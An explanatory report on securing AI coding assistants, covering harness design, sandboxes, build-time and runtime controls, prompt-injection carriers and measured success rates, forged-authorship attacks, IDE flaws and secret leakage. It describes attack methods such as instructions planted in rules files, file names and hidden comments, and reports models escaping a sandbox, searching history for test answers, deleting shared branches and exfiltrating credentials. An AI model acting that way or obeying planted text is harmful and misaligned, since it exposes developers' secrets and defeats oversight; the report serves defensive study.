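# Security of AI coding assistants: checks before they run and controls while they run

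## What coding assistants do, where they run, and what build time and runtime mean

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to read a codebase, edit files and run commands for a developer. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, and Cursor. Simpler tools complete the line a programmer is typing and use only the open file as context. Newer ones work across a whole project, and one request can set off dozens of searches, edits and commands before the developer gets a response.

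That shift changed the security problem. When a tool only suggests code, a person has to act on the suggestion before it can have any effect. An assistant that runs commands can delete a shared database, or send a password to a stranger, before anyone has reviewed the command. Developers and their employers protect themselves partly by inspecting the code the assistant wrote, or its settings and add-ons, before they are used, and partly by approving, confining, blocking or recording what the assistant does as it works. Vendors call the first kind of protection "build time" and the second "runtime", though they don't all use the terms the same way.

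### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer clones a stranger's repository (downloads a copy of the project), finds that some of its tests fail, and asks the assistant to fix them. A language model cannot do this alone because it produces only text. It relies on a harness, the ordinary software around it that turns its output into file edits, commands and network requests. The harness also holds the permission rules. Anthropic describes Claude Code as a harness that supplies the model with tools and manages what the model sees.

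The harness starts by assembling a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's harness includes: descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders commands may write to and whether they have network access, any standing instructions, the current folder and, last, the developer's request. Many of the standing instructions come from a rules file, a project file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the assistant loads every time it starts. It typically explains how to run the tests or which coding conventions the team follows, but in a freshly cloned repository a stranger may have written it. Codex labels the file's instructions "user", the same label it gives the developer's request.

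The model now replies with a request for an action. Anthropic traces a task like this one through four passes:

1. The model requests a run of the test suite. The harness runs it and adds the output, three failures, to the conversation.
2. The model requests the contents of the source file and the test file, and the harness returns them.
3. The model requests an edit to the source file and then another test run. All three tests pass.
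4. The model produces a plain message reporting the fix. The message contains no request for a tool, so the loop ends.

At each pass, the harness sends the model the conversation so far and the new results. Text from a file or an error message is therefore in the same prompt as the developer's request, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model may follow them.

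Controls can be applied at the harness in this loop. Since the model can only make requests, the harness can run a command, hold it until someone approves it, or refuse it. A refusal goes back to the model as the result of its request, and the model will typically try a different approach or report that it could not proceed. A control therefore has to work against later attempts as well as the first.

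Even the first pass carries some risk, because the test suite is a program written by a stranger, and it runs with whatever access the harness gives to commands.

Add-ons can give an assistant more tools and data. If the bug report is in an issue tracker, the harness may fetch it through an MCP server, a program that provides such tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. The server's tools appear in the prompt beside the built-in ones, and the model requests them in the same way, but the harness may confine them differently. Codex has a sandbox, a boundary enforced outside the model that limits the files, processes and network a command can reach. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, and MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A developer can read a local server's code and pin its version, but a remote server can change its behaviour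 after the developer has approved it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats this difference as more important than it looks.

A skill or plugin is an installable package of instructions, and often scripts, that extends an assistant. A team might write a skill that describes its routine for checking a fix. In Claude Code, the model sees only a short description of each skill at the start, and the harness loads the full text when the model uses the skill. Many harnesses also support hooks, which are commands or small programs that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop, such as just before a tool call. *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, Microsoft's guide for its Visual Studio Code editor, warns that plugins, MCP servers, skills and hooks can all include code that runs in the developer's environment. A cloned repository can contain hooks and MCP settings, so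 some of what a stranger put there can affect the developer's machine without passing through the model.

### Four places where the loop runs

Claude Code runs the same loop in a code editor, in a terminal, in a build pipeline and on a hosted machine, and its competitors run in mostly the same places. Security differs between these settings because the machine that runs the commands determines whose privileges the assistant has, which secrets (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system) it can reach, and whether a person is watching.

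An assistant running in an editor or terminal on a laptop starts with the developer's own privileges. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The assistant can also reach the developer's secrets, including login keys, cloud credentials and the passwords in project settings files. In *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, the code-hosting company GitLab similarly warns that its local agents run without a container and have direct access to system resources.

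Default restrictions differ more between products than between the editor and the terminal. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the same defaults for the editor and terminal versions of Codex: the operating system lets commands write only inside the current project and blocks their network access. Copilot's sandbox in Visual Studio Code, by contrast, leaves outbound network access open unless the developer restricts it. The editor does add a check when a project is opened. According to Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, an unfamiliar project opens in a restricted mode that disables agents until the developer declares the project trusted.

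A developer is usually present in both places, but now may not review each action. Claude Code used to ask for permission before it edited a file or ran a command. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that Anthropic would start new sessions on most plans in "auto mode" from 14 August 2026. Current versions start all interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions in this mode. An automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks a proposed action in place of a person, then checks most actions in the background. The developer can still interrupt but doesn't have to read each command before it runs.

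A build pipeline automatically tests, packages and releases software whenever someone submits a change. In a pipeline, the assistant is one step in a job, such as reviewing a proposed change or repairing a broken build, and it has the job's privileges instead of a person's. Those privileges can be broad. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) reports that on GitHub Actions, the company's pipeline service, everything in a job shares a single zone of trust by default, and access tokens sit where every process on the machine can read them. The paper presents a GitHub product built to separate the assistant from those tokens, but there is little reason to doubt its description because it concerns a weakness in GitHub's own service. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* likewise warns that Codex has broad access on these machines unless the developer restricts it. By default, OpenAI's action removes administrator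 rights before Codex starts and lets only people who can already write to the repository trigger it.

The second limit covers less than it seems to, because a trusted colleague may start the job while the text that the assistant reads, such as the description of a proposed change, comes from an outsider. No one watches the job as it runs. When Claude Code runs without a user interface and its automated reviewer keeps blocking actions, the harness cannot prompt a user, so it ends the process.

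When an assistant runs on a hosted machine, the vendor runs it in the cloud, usually on a new machine for each task. The machine receives a copy of the repository, and the assistant has only the privileges that the vendor and the customer give it. GitHub lets its Copilot cloud agent write to only one branch, a separate line of work within the repository, and requires a person to review and merge the result. The person who asked for the work cannot approve it.

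Vendors also take more care to keep secrets off these machines than off a laptop, where the secrets are already present. Codex's cloud service provides the secrets that customers configure while it sets up the machine, then removes them before the model starts. In the environments that Anthropic hosts, the developer's GitHub credentials never enter the machine. An intermediary on Anthropic's servers attaches them to each request. GitHub says that Copilot's cloud agent has no access to the secrets that a repository stores for its ordinary pipeline jobs.

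When an assistant runs on a hosted machine, people mostly supervise it by checking its work afterwards. Sessions continue after the developer closes their laptop, and some start on a schedule or in response to an event, without anyone requesting that particular task. Review before merging catches a bad change to the code, but it cannot undo a message the assistant has already sent or a change it has already made to an outside service.

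### What "build time" and "runtime" refer to

The terms "build time" and "runtime" come from software engineering, where code is first built and then run. With a coding assistant, both the assistant and the code it writes run, and writers apply the terms to either one without always saying which.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses "build time" for a stage in producing the code. Its *Balancing speed and safety*, which recommends several tools that AWS sells, distinguishes "author-time" controls, which shape what the assistant produces in the editor, from "build-time" controls, which scan that code in the pipeline before release. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, defines build time and runtime by whether the assistant is running. In its product announcement, security teams block unsafe settings at build time, before the assistant executes, and Zenity's software observes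 the assistant and blocks misuse at runtime. AWS's build-time controls therefore apply after the assistant has written the code, while Zenity's apply before it starts. "Runtime" is also used for protecting the finished application in production.

| | Before it runs | While it runs |
|---|---|---|
| **The code the assistant wrote** | A scanner finds a password in the code and stops the release | Monitoring software flags odd behaviour in the live application |
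| **The assistant itself** | A policy check rejects an MCP server that nobody approved | The harness refuses a command that would send a key to an outside address |

The upper right cell is general application security, which applies no matter who or what wrote the code, so we can set it aside. The other three cells give working definitions of build-time checks and runtime controls. A build-time check inspects something before it runs, either the code the assistant wrote (a code scan) or the assistant's settings and add-ons (a configuration check). A runtime control approves, confines, blocks or records the assistant's actions while it works.

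"Before it runs" is ambiguous for code. In the failing-test example, the assistant edited a file and immediately ran the tests to check the edit. A pipeline scan would examine that edit before release, but after the code had already run on the developer's machine. Some author-time controls in AWS's scheme act sooner, such as a scanner that starts whenever the assistant saves a file. If a team has only the pipeline scan, only a runtime control can protect the machine during that first run.

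### Where the harm comes from

Harm can come from five sources that call for somewhat different defences. Four of them appear in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws partly on the company's internal incident log.

**A planted instruction** is text that someone hides in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and that the model follows instead of the developer's request. Of the five, only this one and the deception of a user need an attacker.

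**An honest mistake** occurs when the model misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a disposable test copy. Faulty code is another example, since code can look right and pass its tests but still contain a security hole.

**Excess initiative** means that the model understands the developer's goal but goes further than the developer would have allowed. Anthropic's log includes three cases that the company attributes to this: the model misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic notes that such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

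**A model pursuing aims of its own.** In March 2026 Anthropic, assessing its own models, wrote that it did not see them pursue their own aims in practice, though it tests every model for this before release. Two months later it reported that Claude models had broken out of a sandbox to complete a task and had searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In both cases the model was still working towards the assigned result, so they fit better under excess initiative. But a model with other aims would need the same skill at getting around barriers, and a barrier that can't stop a model from overstepping on an assigned task can't be relied on to stop a model with aims of its own.

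**A deceived or careless user.** A developer may tell the assistant to skip a check that has become annoying, or to run a destructive command without understanding it. Deception is harder to guard against. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request for help, along with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The employee ran it. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Sending data to a place its owner did not authorise is called exfiltration. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude exfiltrated the credentials in 24 of those runs.

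An automated reviewer that compares each action with the user's request has little reason to block these actions, because the user asked for them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the assistant's environment work in such a case. A network rule can block the outgoing message whatever the reason for it, and a file boundary can keep the credentials out of the assistant's reach.

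## Hidden instructions in the material an assistant reads

Prompt injection works because the model receives the developer's request and a stranger's text as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes this for an assistant that is instructed to inspect a bug report and fix the problems in it. The harness joins the instruction and the report into one string, and the model computes its reply from that string, including any instructions that the report's writer put in it.

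Suppose a stranger's bug report describes a fault and also contains an instruction to run a command. The model is trained to follow instructions, so it may request that command. The request has the same form as one that serves the developer, so the harness runs it if the permission rules allow that kind of command.

Harnesses label the parts of a prompt by source, and AI companies train models to give a developer's words priority over a tool's output. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a survey of 78 studies, reports that this training reduces the attacks but does not eliminate them. Labels also help little with rules files. In Codex, these files have the same label as the developer's words, so an instruction planted in one gets the same priority.

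Databases once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection. A website that pasted a visitor's input into a database command could run part of that input as a command. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before adding the input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the same remedy doesn't work for language models because natural language has no fixed grammar that separates commands from data, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. It concludes that software outside the model has to enforce the separation.

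### What can carry a planted instruction

Anything the assistant reads can carry one. The carriers differ in who can write to them and when their text reaches the model.

| Carrier | Who can write to it | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files, including code comments, READMEs and file names | The project's authors and anyone whose code they accept | When the assistant lists or opens the file |
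| Rules files | The project's authors, or whoever shared the file online | At the start of every session |
| Issues, comments and descriptions of proposed changes | In a public repository, usually anyone with an account | When a developer or an automated job points the assistant to them |
| Tool outputs | The tool's operator, and whoever wrote the data it fetches | After each use of the tool |
| Web pages | The site's owner and often its visitors | When the assistant searches the web or opens a link |

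A rules file is the most powerful place to hide instructions because the assistant is supposed to obey it. Shared skills carry a similar risk. File names can also contain instructions and are easier to overlook. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the editor Windsurf, which added file names to the prompt, so an instruction in a file name could make it leak data.

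Tool outputs are hard to vet because a trustworthy tool can fetch untrustworthy text. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a README containing malicious instructions into the model's prompt. Reviewing the connector's code would not reveal the problem.

A person reading the same material may not see the instruction. GitHub's pages don't display some text, such as comments in the page's markup, but an assistant that fetches the raw text receives it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), who work at the security vendor Radware, searched for such text in 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments, mostly from the year to September 2026. They found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI systems. In two thirds of these, projects were using the text to coordinate their own agents. Only 43 were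 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched. A separate search of two million READMEs found four more attacks.

The attacks were rare, but 24 of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, such as one that sorts incoming issues, and 19 tried to steal secrets. The count leaves out instructions in plain view, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

The census also illustrates how hard it is to find such text by scanning. The researchers' language-model classifier labelled 1,019 of the items that reached manual review as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of them, which is about 30 false alarms for each real attack. The classifier had given the other 11 attacks a milder label.

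### How often the attacks work

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) published an early large-scale measurement of these attacks in *Your AI, My Shell*. Their test framework, AIShellJack, plants an instruction in a rules file, opens the project in an editor, asks the assistant to reorganise the code, and records which commands run. They wrote 314 planted instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they reach a system. They tested mid-2025 versions of Cursor (1.2.2) and GitHub Copilot (1.102) on five public codebases, with both assistants set to run commands without asking for approval.

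When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the codebase. The team compared Cursor and Copilot on one of the codebases, where 83.4% of attacks succeeded against Cursor in this mode, 52.2% against Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 41.1% against Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later papers often cite these results as a range of 41% to 84%.

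The team counted an attack as successful when the assistant ran a command that matched the planted instruction, even if the command didn't finish its work. Two researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successes in it were complete. Each test ran only once.

The set-up favoured the attacker because nobody approved commands and the default request included an instruction to follow the rules file. Removing the mention of that file made no difference in a smaller trial, where 18 of 20 attacks still worked. The wording of the planted text mattered far more. One rewording cut successes to zero out of 20 and another cut them to one, so the headline rates partly reflect how well the researchers phrased their attacks.

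Blocking the terminal would not have been enough. When the planted text asked the assistant to put the command into the project's code instead, the assistant did so in 88.2% of 314 tests. The command would then run the next time the developer ran the program.

These measurements are of 2025 products. In tests on newer models, the rates are lower in some settings and high in others. *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) found that standard injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude Code also completed far fewer of its assigned tasks, 36.7% compared with 70.0% for Codex. Both makers had released newer models by October.

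Rules files remain a weak point. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested text planted in these files to make an assistant use a software package with an invented name. An attacker could then register that name and fill the package with malicious code. Of the assistants tested, the attack worked least often on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, but it still succeeded on 31% to 59% of tasks, depending on the task set. The attack probably works because the instruction looks harmless, since rules files normally tell an assistant which packages to use.

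The developer's request also affects how often these attacks succeed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted instructions in repositories and varied the request. Asking the assistant to run the tests, as in the failing-test example, produced the highest attack success rate and the fewest warnings to the user. This held for all four combinations of product and model, including Codex with GPT-5.5.

Current models did much better against the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected from GitHub. When the researchers replayed the attacks on five models, only one, a small and fast model, carried any out, and it did so in 19% of cases. No attack worked once the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text. Real attackers may so far be less skilled than researchers.

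### One attempt or a hundred

Vendors often report far lower attack success rates, and these depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The rate rose to between 5% and 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

Both figures can be true of the same model. The 0.1% is the chance that a single attack works, and the 5% to 6% is the chance that at least one of 100 works when the attacker can revise each attempt after seeing how the last one failed. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The measured rate is lower. Rounding may account for some of the difference, but the attempts are also probably not independent, since repeated attacks eventually succeed in some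 scenarios and keep failing in others.

Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, show this more clearly. The Decoder reported that a single strong attack succeeded against it in 4.7% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark. If attempts were independent, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts, but the measured success rate was 63%.

Gray Swan also ran a public competition, analysed in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of them coding tasks. An attack counted as a success if it caused the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, kept any mention of it out of the assistant's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with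 attempts, so the attackers did not run out of attacks that worked.

Which figure matters depends on the setting. A poisoned file that a developer opens once gives the attacker about one attempt. An assistant that reads every new issue in a public project gives a stranger as many attempts as they want, although the stranger may not see how each one failed. The competitors could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, information that real attackers usually lack.

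Claude models scored almost perfectly on the older benchmark, and a new one has replaced it. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the new benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, and it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, other tools and graphical interfaces. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the July results.

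| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Older | About 0.1% | 5% to 6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| Muse Spark | Newer | – | 16.5% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer | – | 20.0% after 15 |

Rates from the two benchmarks are not comparable, and Anthropic had an interest in the newer comparison because it helped build the test. The scores also mix coding with other work, and coding may be easier to defend. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

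### How an ordinary editor feature completes the attack

In December 2025, The Hacker News reported that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found over 30 flaws in AI code editors and their extensions, including Cursor, Windsurf, Copilot and Zed. He called them IDEsaster, after "integrated development environment" (IDE), a code editor with built-in tools. Twenty-four of the flaws received entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

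The attacks combine three things. A planted instruction redirects the model, the assistant takes an action that needs no approval, and that action sets off an ordinary feature of the editor. The editor's makers had built those features for human users, long before an assistant could trigger them. The flaws fall into three classes:

- **Leaks through features that contact outside addresses.** The assistant reads a sensitive file and writes another file that causes the editor to fetch something from the internet. The editor's request carries the data out.
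- **Changes to editor settings.** The assistant edits a setting that determines which program the editor uses for some routine job, and the editor then runs the attacker's program.
- **Changes to workspace files.** These files hold the configuration for a group of folders. Altering them can override the editor's settings, again with the result that the attacker's code runs.

The two classes that run code depend on the assistant being able to write files without approval, which many editors allowed by default inside the project folder. A developer who manually approves each command but lets file edits through is therefore less protected than they might think. Maloyan and Namiot describe a related flaw in Copilot, which could edit the setting that controlled its own approvals. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 by requiring users to turn on automatic approval explicitly.

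Vendors have fixed many of the individual flaws. The general problem is harder to fix because an editor has hundreds of features, and any of them might do something dangerous when an assistant edits a particular file. Some project settings can run code before the developer agrees to trust the project, which is a problem for configuration checks to address.

### Forged authorship

A cautious developer might tell the assistant to act only on advice from a project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code. In July 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an attacker can defeat this rule without giving the model any new instruction. They call the method agent data injection.

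When an assistant fetches the comments on an issue, each comment arrives as a record containing the author's name, supplied by the code-hosting service, and the text, supplied by the commenter. An attacker can write a comment whose text imitates the layout of these records, so that it seems to contain another comment by a maintainer. Ordinary software would still treat all of it as one comment by a stranger, but a model infers the structure from how the text looks, so even an inexact imitation can mislead it. If the developer has asked for the maintainer's fix, the misled assistant applies the attacker's fix.

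The team made this work against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the terminal, and ran an attacker's command on the developer's machine. In another attack on the same three products, the description of a proposed change contained a forged record of the assistant inspecting the code and finding it harmless. The model treated the record as real and merged a malicious change. By default, all three products ask for approval before running commands. But the explanation they displayed was based on the forged information, so a developer would have seen a seemingly sensible reason to approve.

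Choi and colleagues then compared forged data with planted instructions in simulated office tasks, such as email and banking, using GPT-5.2. Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases under any of the defences they tried. Forged data succeeded in 49.1% of cases with no added defence. A filter trained to recognise injections caught none of the 108 forgeries. A separate model that checked whether each action fitted the user's request let 94 of them through, because the actions did fit the request.

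Asking the model to decide from the text whom to trust does not work because the model misreads who wrote it, but the service's record of the author stays correct. A harness that used that record to discard strangers' comments before the model saw them would therefore still work.

### Whether the weakness is permanent

People who disagree about whether prompt injection can be solved often mean different things by "solved". Some mean that no attack ever works, and others mean that attacks work too rarely to matter.

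Under the stricter meaning, there is a strong case that the problem is permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that current kinds of model cannot prevent every injection, because they represent trusted and untrusted text in the same way and so cannot reliably recover where a passage came from. Untrusted text also enters the computation that determines what the model does next. Training can never guarantee that the model will resist every paraphrase of an instruction, because there are endlessly many paraphrases and training covers a finite number of examples.

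The proof does not rule out future models that enforce a boundary between instructions and data. It also sets no minimum failure rate, so a model that failed once in a billion attempts would be consistent with it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, which is also a claim about complete prevention.

The more practical worry is that attackers adapt. Maloyan and Namiot compiled results for six detection filters that, according to their developers, each let through less than 12% of attacks. When attackers adjusted their methods to the filter, the filters let through between 78% and 93%. Agent data injection is another example, since it works on models that almost never obey a planted instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes more generally that even perfect separation of instructions from data would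 leave an agent vulnerable to false data.

The best evidence that training can make attacks rare comes from Anthropic's models. Within about half a year, the success rate after 100 attempts on Gray Swan's older benchmark fell from 63% for Opus 4.5 to between 5% and 6% for Opus 4.7. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios. Safeguards around the model contributed to that result. Without them, according to Anthropic, the success rate was 3.70%, still far below the 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

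Similarly, an assistant running on Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 injection attempts in an informal public challenge. Willison (2026) discussed the challenge and concluded that training does appear to make these attacks much harder. If the attempts were independent, this result would put the true success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, though only for attackers like those who took part. Willison still advised against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

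Progress has been uneven across the industry. In the July comparison, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, barely less than the 20.8% for its predecessor. Some companies also publish little data for outsiders to judge by. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI published only one injection score, for one kind of use, and that Google published none for its Gemini 3 models.

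System design can provide protection that training cannot, but it can also prevent the agent from completing ordinary tasks. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, one defence stopped every forgery by tracking where each piece of data came from and blocking actions that depended on untrusted sources. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. A less strict defence, which limited actions by policy, kept the completion rate at 81.4% but let 22.2% of the forgeries through.

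The evidence suggests that prompt injection can become rare, at least for planted instructions and the best-trained models, but not that it can be ruled out. Whether a rare failure is tolerable depends on how many texts from strangers the assistant reads and what it can do when an injection succeeds. A 2% chance of a bad edit that someone will review is a nuisance, but a 2% chance of losing the keys to a company's servers is unacceptable, and better training alone won't remove that risk.

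## How passwords and keys leak through coding assistants

An assistant on a developer's laptop can usually read every secret the developer can, and the laptop may hold many. In late 2025 a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and collected secrets from the machines that installed it. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the 6,943 affected machines held 33,185 different secrets. At least 3,760 still worked when the company, which sells secret scanning, checked them. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build outputs and tool caches.

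An assistant trying to fix a failing test may open some of those files for good reasons. Any secrets in them can then leak by five routes, and a repository scanner covers only some of these routes.

| Route | Where the secret ends up | Can a repository scanner find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the secret, and the harness sends it to the model provider as context | The provider's servers, and those of any company in between | No |
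| The assistant writes it into code that someone commits | The repository and its history | Yes |
| Someone stores it in an MCP configuration file | The developer's machine, and the repository if the file goes in too | Only once the file is in the repository |
| A command prints it into a log or a public comment | The pipeline's records or a discussion page | Only if the scanner also covers those places |
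| A planted or deceptive instruction makes the assistant send it out | A server that the attacker controls | No |

### Secrets that travel to the model provider

When an assistant opens a settings file that contains a database password, the harness sends the file's text to the company that runs the model, and sends it again with each later request in the conversation. This happens without an attacker, even if the finished code contains no secrets. The risk depends on how the provider and any intermediary handle the text.

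From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, tested whether passwords and keys sent to AI services leak. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that his team sent nearly two million prompts containing decoy passwords, keys and web addresses. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that each decoy went to one provider in one request, so any use of it showed that someone had seen that prompt. The team found signs of break-ins at at least three hosting providers. Thieves took a couple of hundred decoy keys for AWS accounts, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests.

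Privacy settings did not reliably help. UA.News reports that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the decoy web addresses in more than half of the requests to its models, including about two thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or no retention.

These results mostly concern intermediaries and the hosts behind them. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* reports that the prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosting companies. Moore advises developers to run models on their own machines or, failing that, to use a major provider directly. The study therefore provides little evidence about the risk to someone who uses Claude Code or Codex through its maker's own service.

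OpenRouter removed three providers after the study. Together AI, a hosting company, said that an AI coding agent had exposed one of its repository credentials on GitHub. A third party used the credential to download customers' stored prompts from June and July, along with any secrets in them.

An attacker who can change where the harness sends its requests can steal a user's login token without breaking into the provider. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a test by Forever Security, a firm that sells monitoring for AI agents. A planted rules file contained an instruction for Claude Code to save a settings change that would send its requests to another server, described as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code saved the change in about half of the tests. Each redirected request included the user's login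 token, which the researchers used to take over the account.

Developers can also make this mistake without an attacker prompting them. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes how a researcher put a decoy model server on the internet. Directories of free AI services soon listed it, and a real coding assistant sent it a session with the full conversation history.

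### Secrets in committed code

A commit is a saved set of changes to a repository, and anyone can read a public commit. GitGuardian scanned public commits on GitHub and found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew faster, by about 43% to 1.94 billion, so secrets per 1,000 commits fell slightly, from about 15.7 to 14.8. The record number of secrets reflects the growth in published code.

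GitGuardian also reports that commits naming Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* applied this result to AI assistants in general, but the result covers only Claude Code. Claude Code's commits made up 0.4% of the total and 0.9% of the leaks.

GitGuardian counted a commit as an AI commit if an AI tool's own GitHub account had authored or pushed it, or if it carried a "Co-Authored-By" line with the tool's email address. The Claude Code comparison used that line, so commits made with the assistant but without the line counted as human. This would tend to make any real difference look smaller. The line also doesn't show whether the assistant or the developer added the secret.

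Claude Code's leak rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13, the same as the human rate, so the year's "twice as likely to leak" figure was already out of date. Its labelled commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

The yearly figure is also hard to reconcile with the monthly ones. A rate of 3.2% is 32 per 1,000 commits, which is higher than the worst month, but a yearly average cannot exceed the highest monthly rate. It should be well below that peak, because December had a low rate and accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the year's Claude Code commits. GitGuardian doesn't explain the discrepancy, though it may have counted the yearly and monthly figures differently.

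Even a well-measured gap would not show that Claude Code causes leaks. From April onward, its commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, and a larger commit has more places where a secret could appear. If leaks rise in proportion to lines, commit size alone would explain most of the August gap. The people and projects probably differed too. Someone connecting a new app to five online services handles more keys than someone fixing an old library, whatever tools they use.

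GitGuardian suggests that the later improvement came from the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, or from changes in how people worked with the tool. But the rate had been falling since August, and the number of users was growing quickly. GitGuardian's comparison can't show whether the assistant caused the gap, and the company warns against treating it as a simple failure of the tool. To test for cause, researchers would need to give similar tasks to similar developers, with and without the assistant, and count the secrets per line of code.

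### Configuration files, logs and comments

An MCP server often needs a key to the service it connects to, and the easiest place to put the key is the server's configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when the company checked. It partly blames the setup guides for popular servers, which show the key written directly into the file. A developer who follows such a guide and then publishes the whole project folder also publishes the key.

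Private repositories probably hold many more secrets than public ones. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the internal incidents it recorded in 2025, 28% began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where a scanner that reads only repositories would have missed them.

Assistants can also leak secrets outside code when they post their work where others can read it. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how an assistant in a build pipeline may run a command that reveals a secret and then publish the output in a public comment.

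### How scanners recognise a secret

The most dependable method is to look for **known key formats**. Many services issue keys that start with the same few characters, and some keys include a checksum that the scanner can verify. In 2025, 55.4% of the secrets GitGuardian found matched a detector for a specific service. The method fails when a service is too new for anyone to have written a detector. GitGuardian gives the example of DeepSeek, an AI company that had 113,000 of its keys leak in 2025.

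Passwords and home-made tokens have no standard format, so scanners also measure **randomness**. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is a given character's share of the string, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. In "password", s appears twice among the eight characters and the other six letters appear once each, so the score is 6 × (1/8 × 3) + (1/4 × 2) = 2.75. A hexadecimal string uses 16 symbols, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. In a long random hexadecimal string, each symbol makes up about a sixteenth of the characters, so the score approaches log₂ 16 = 4.

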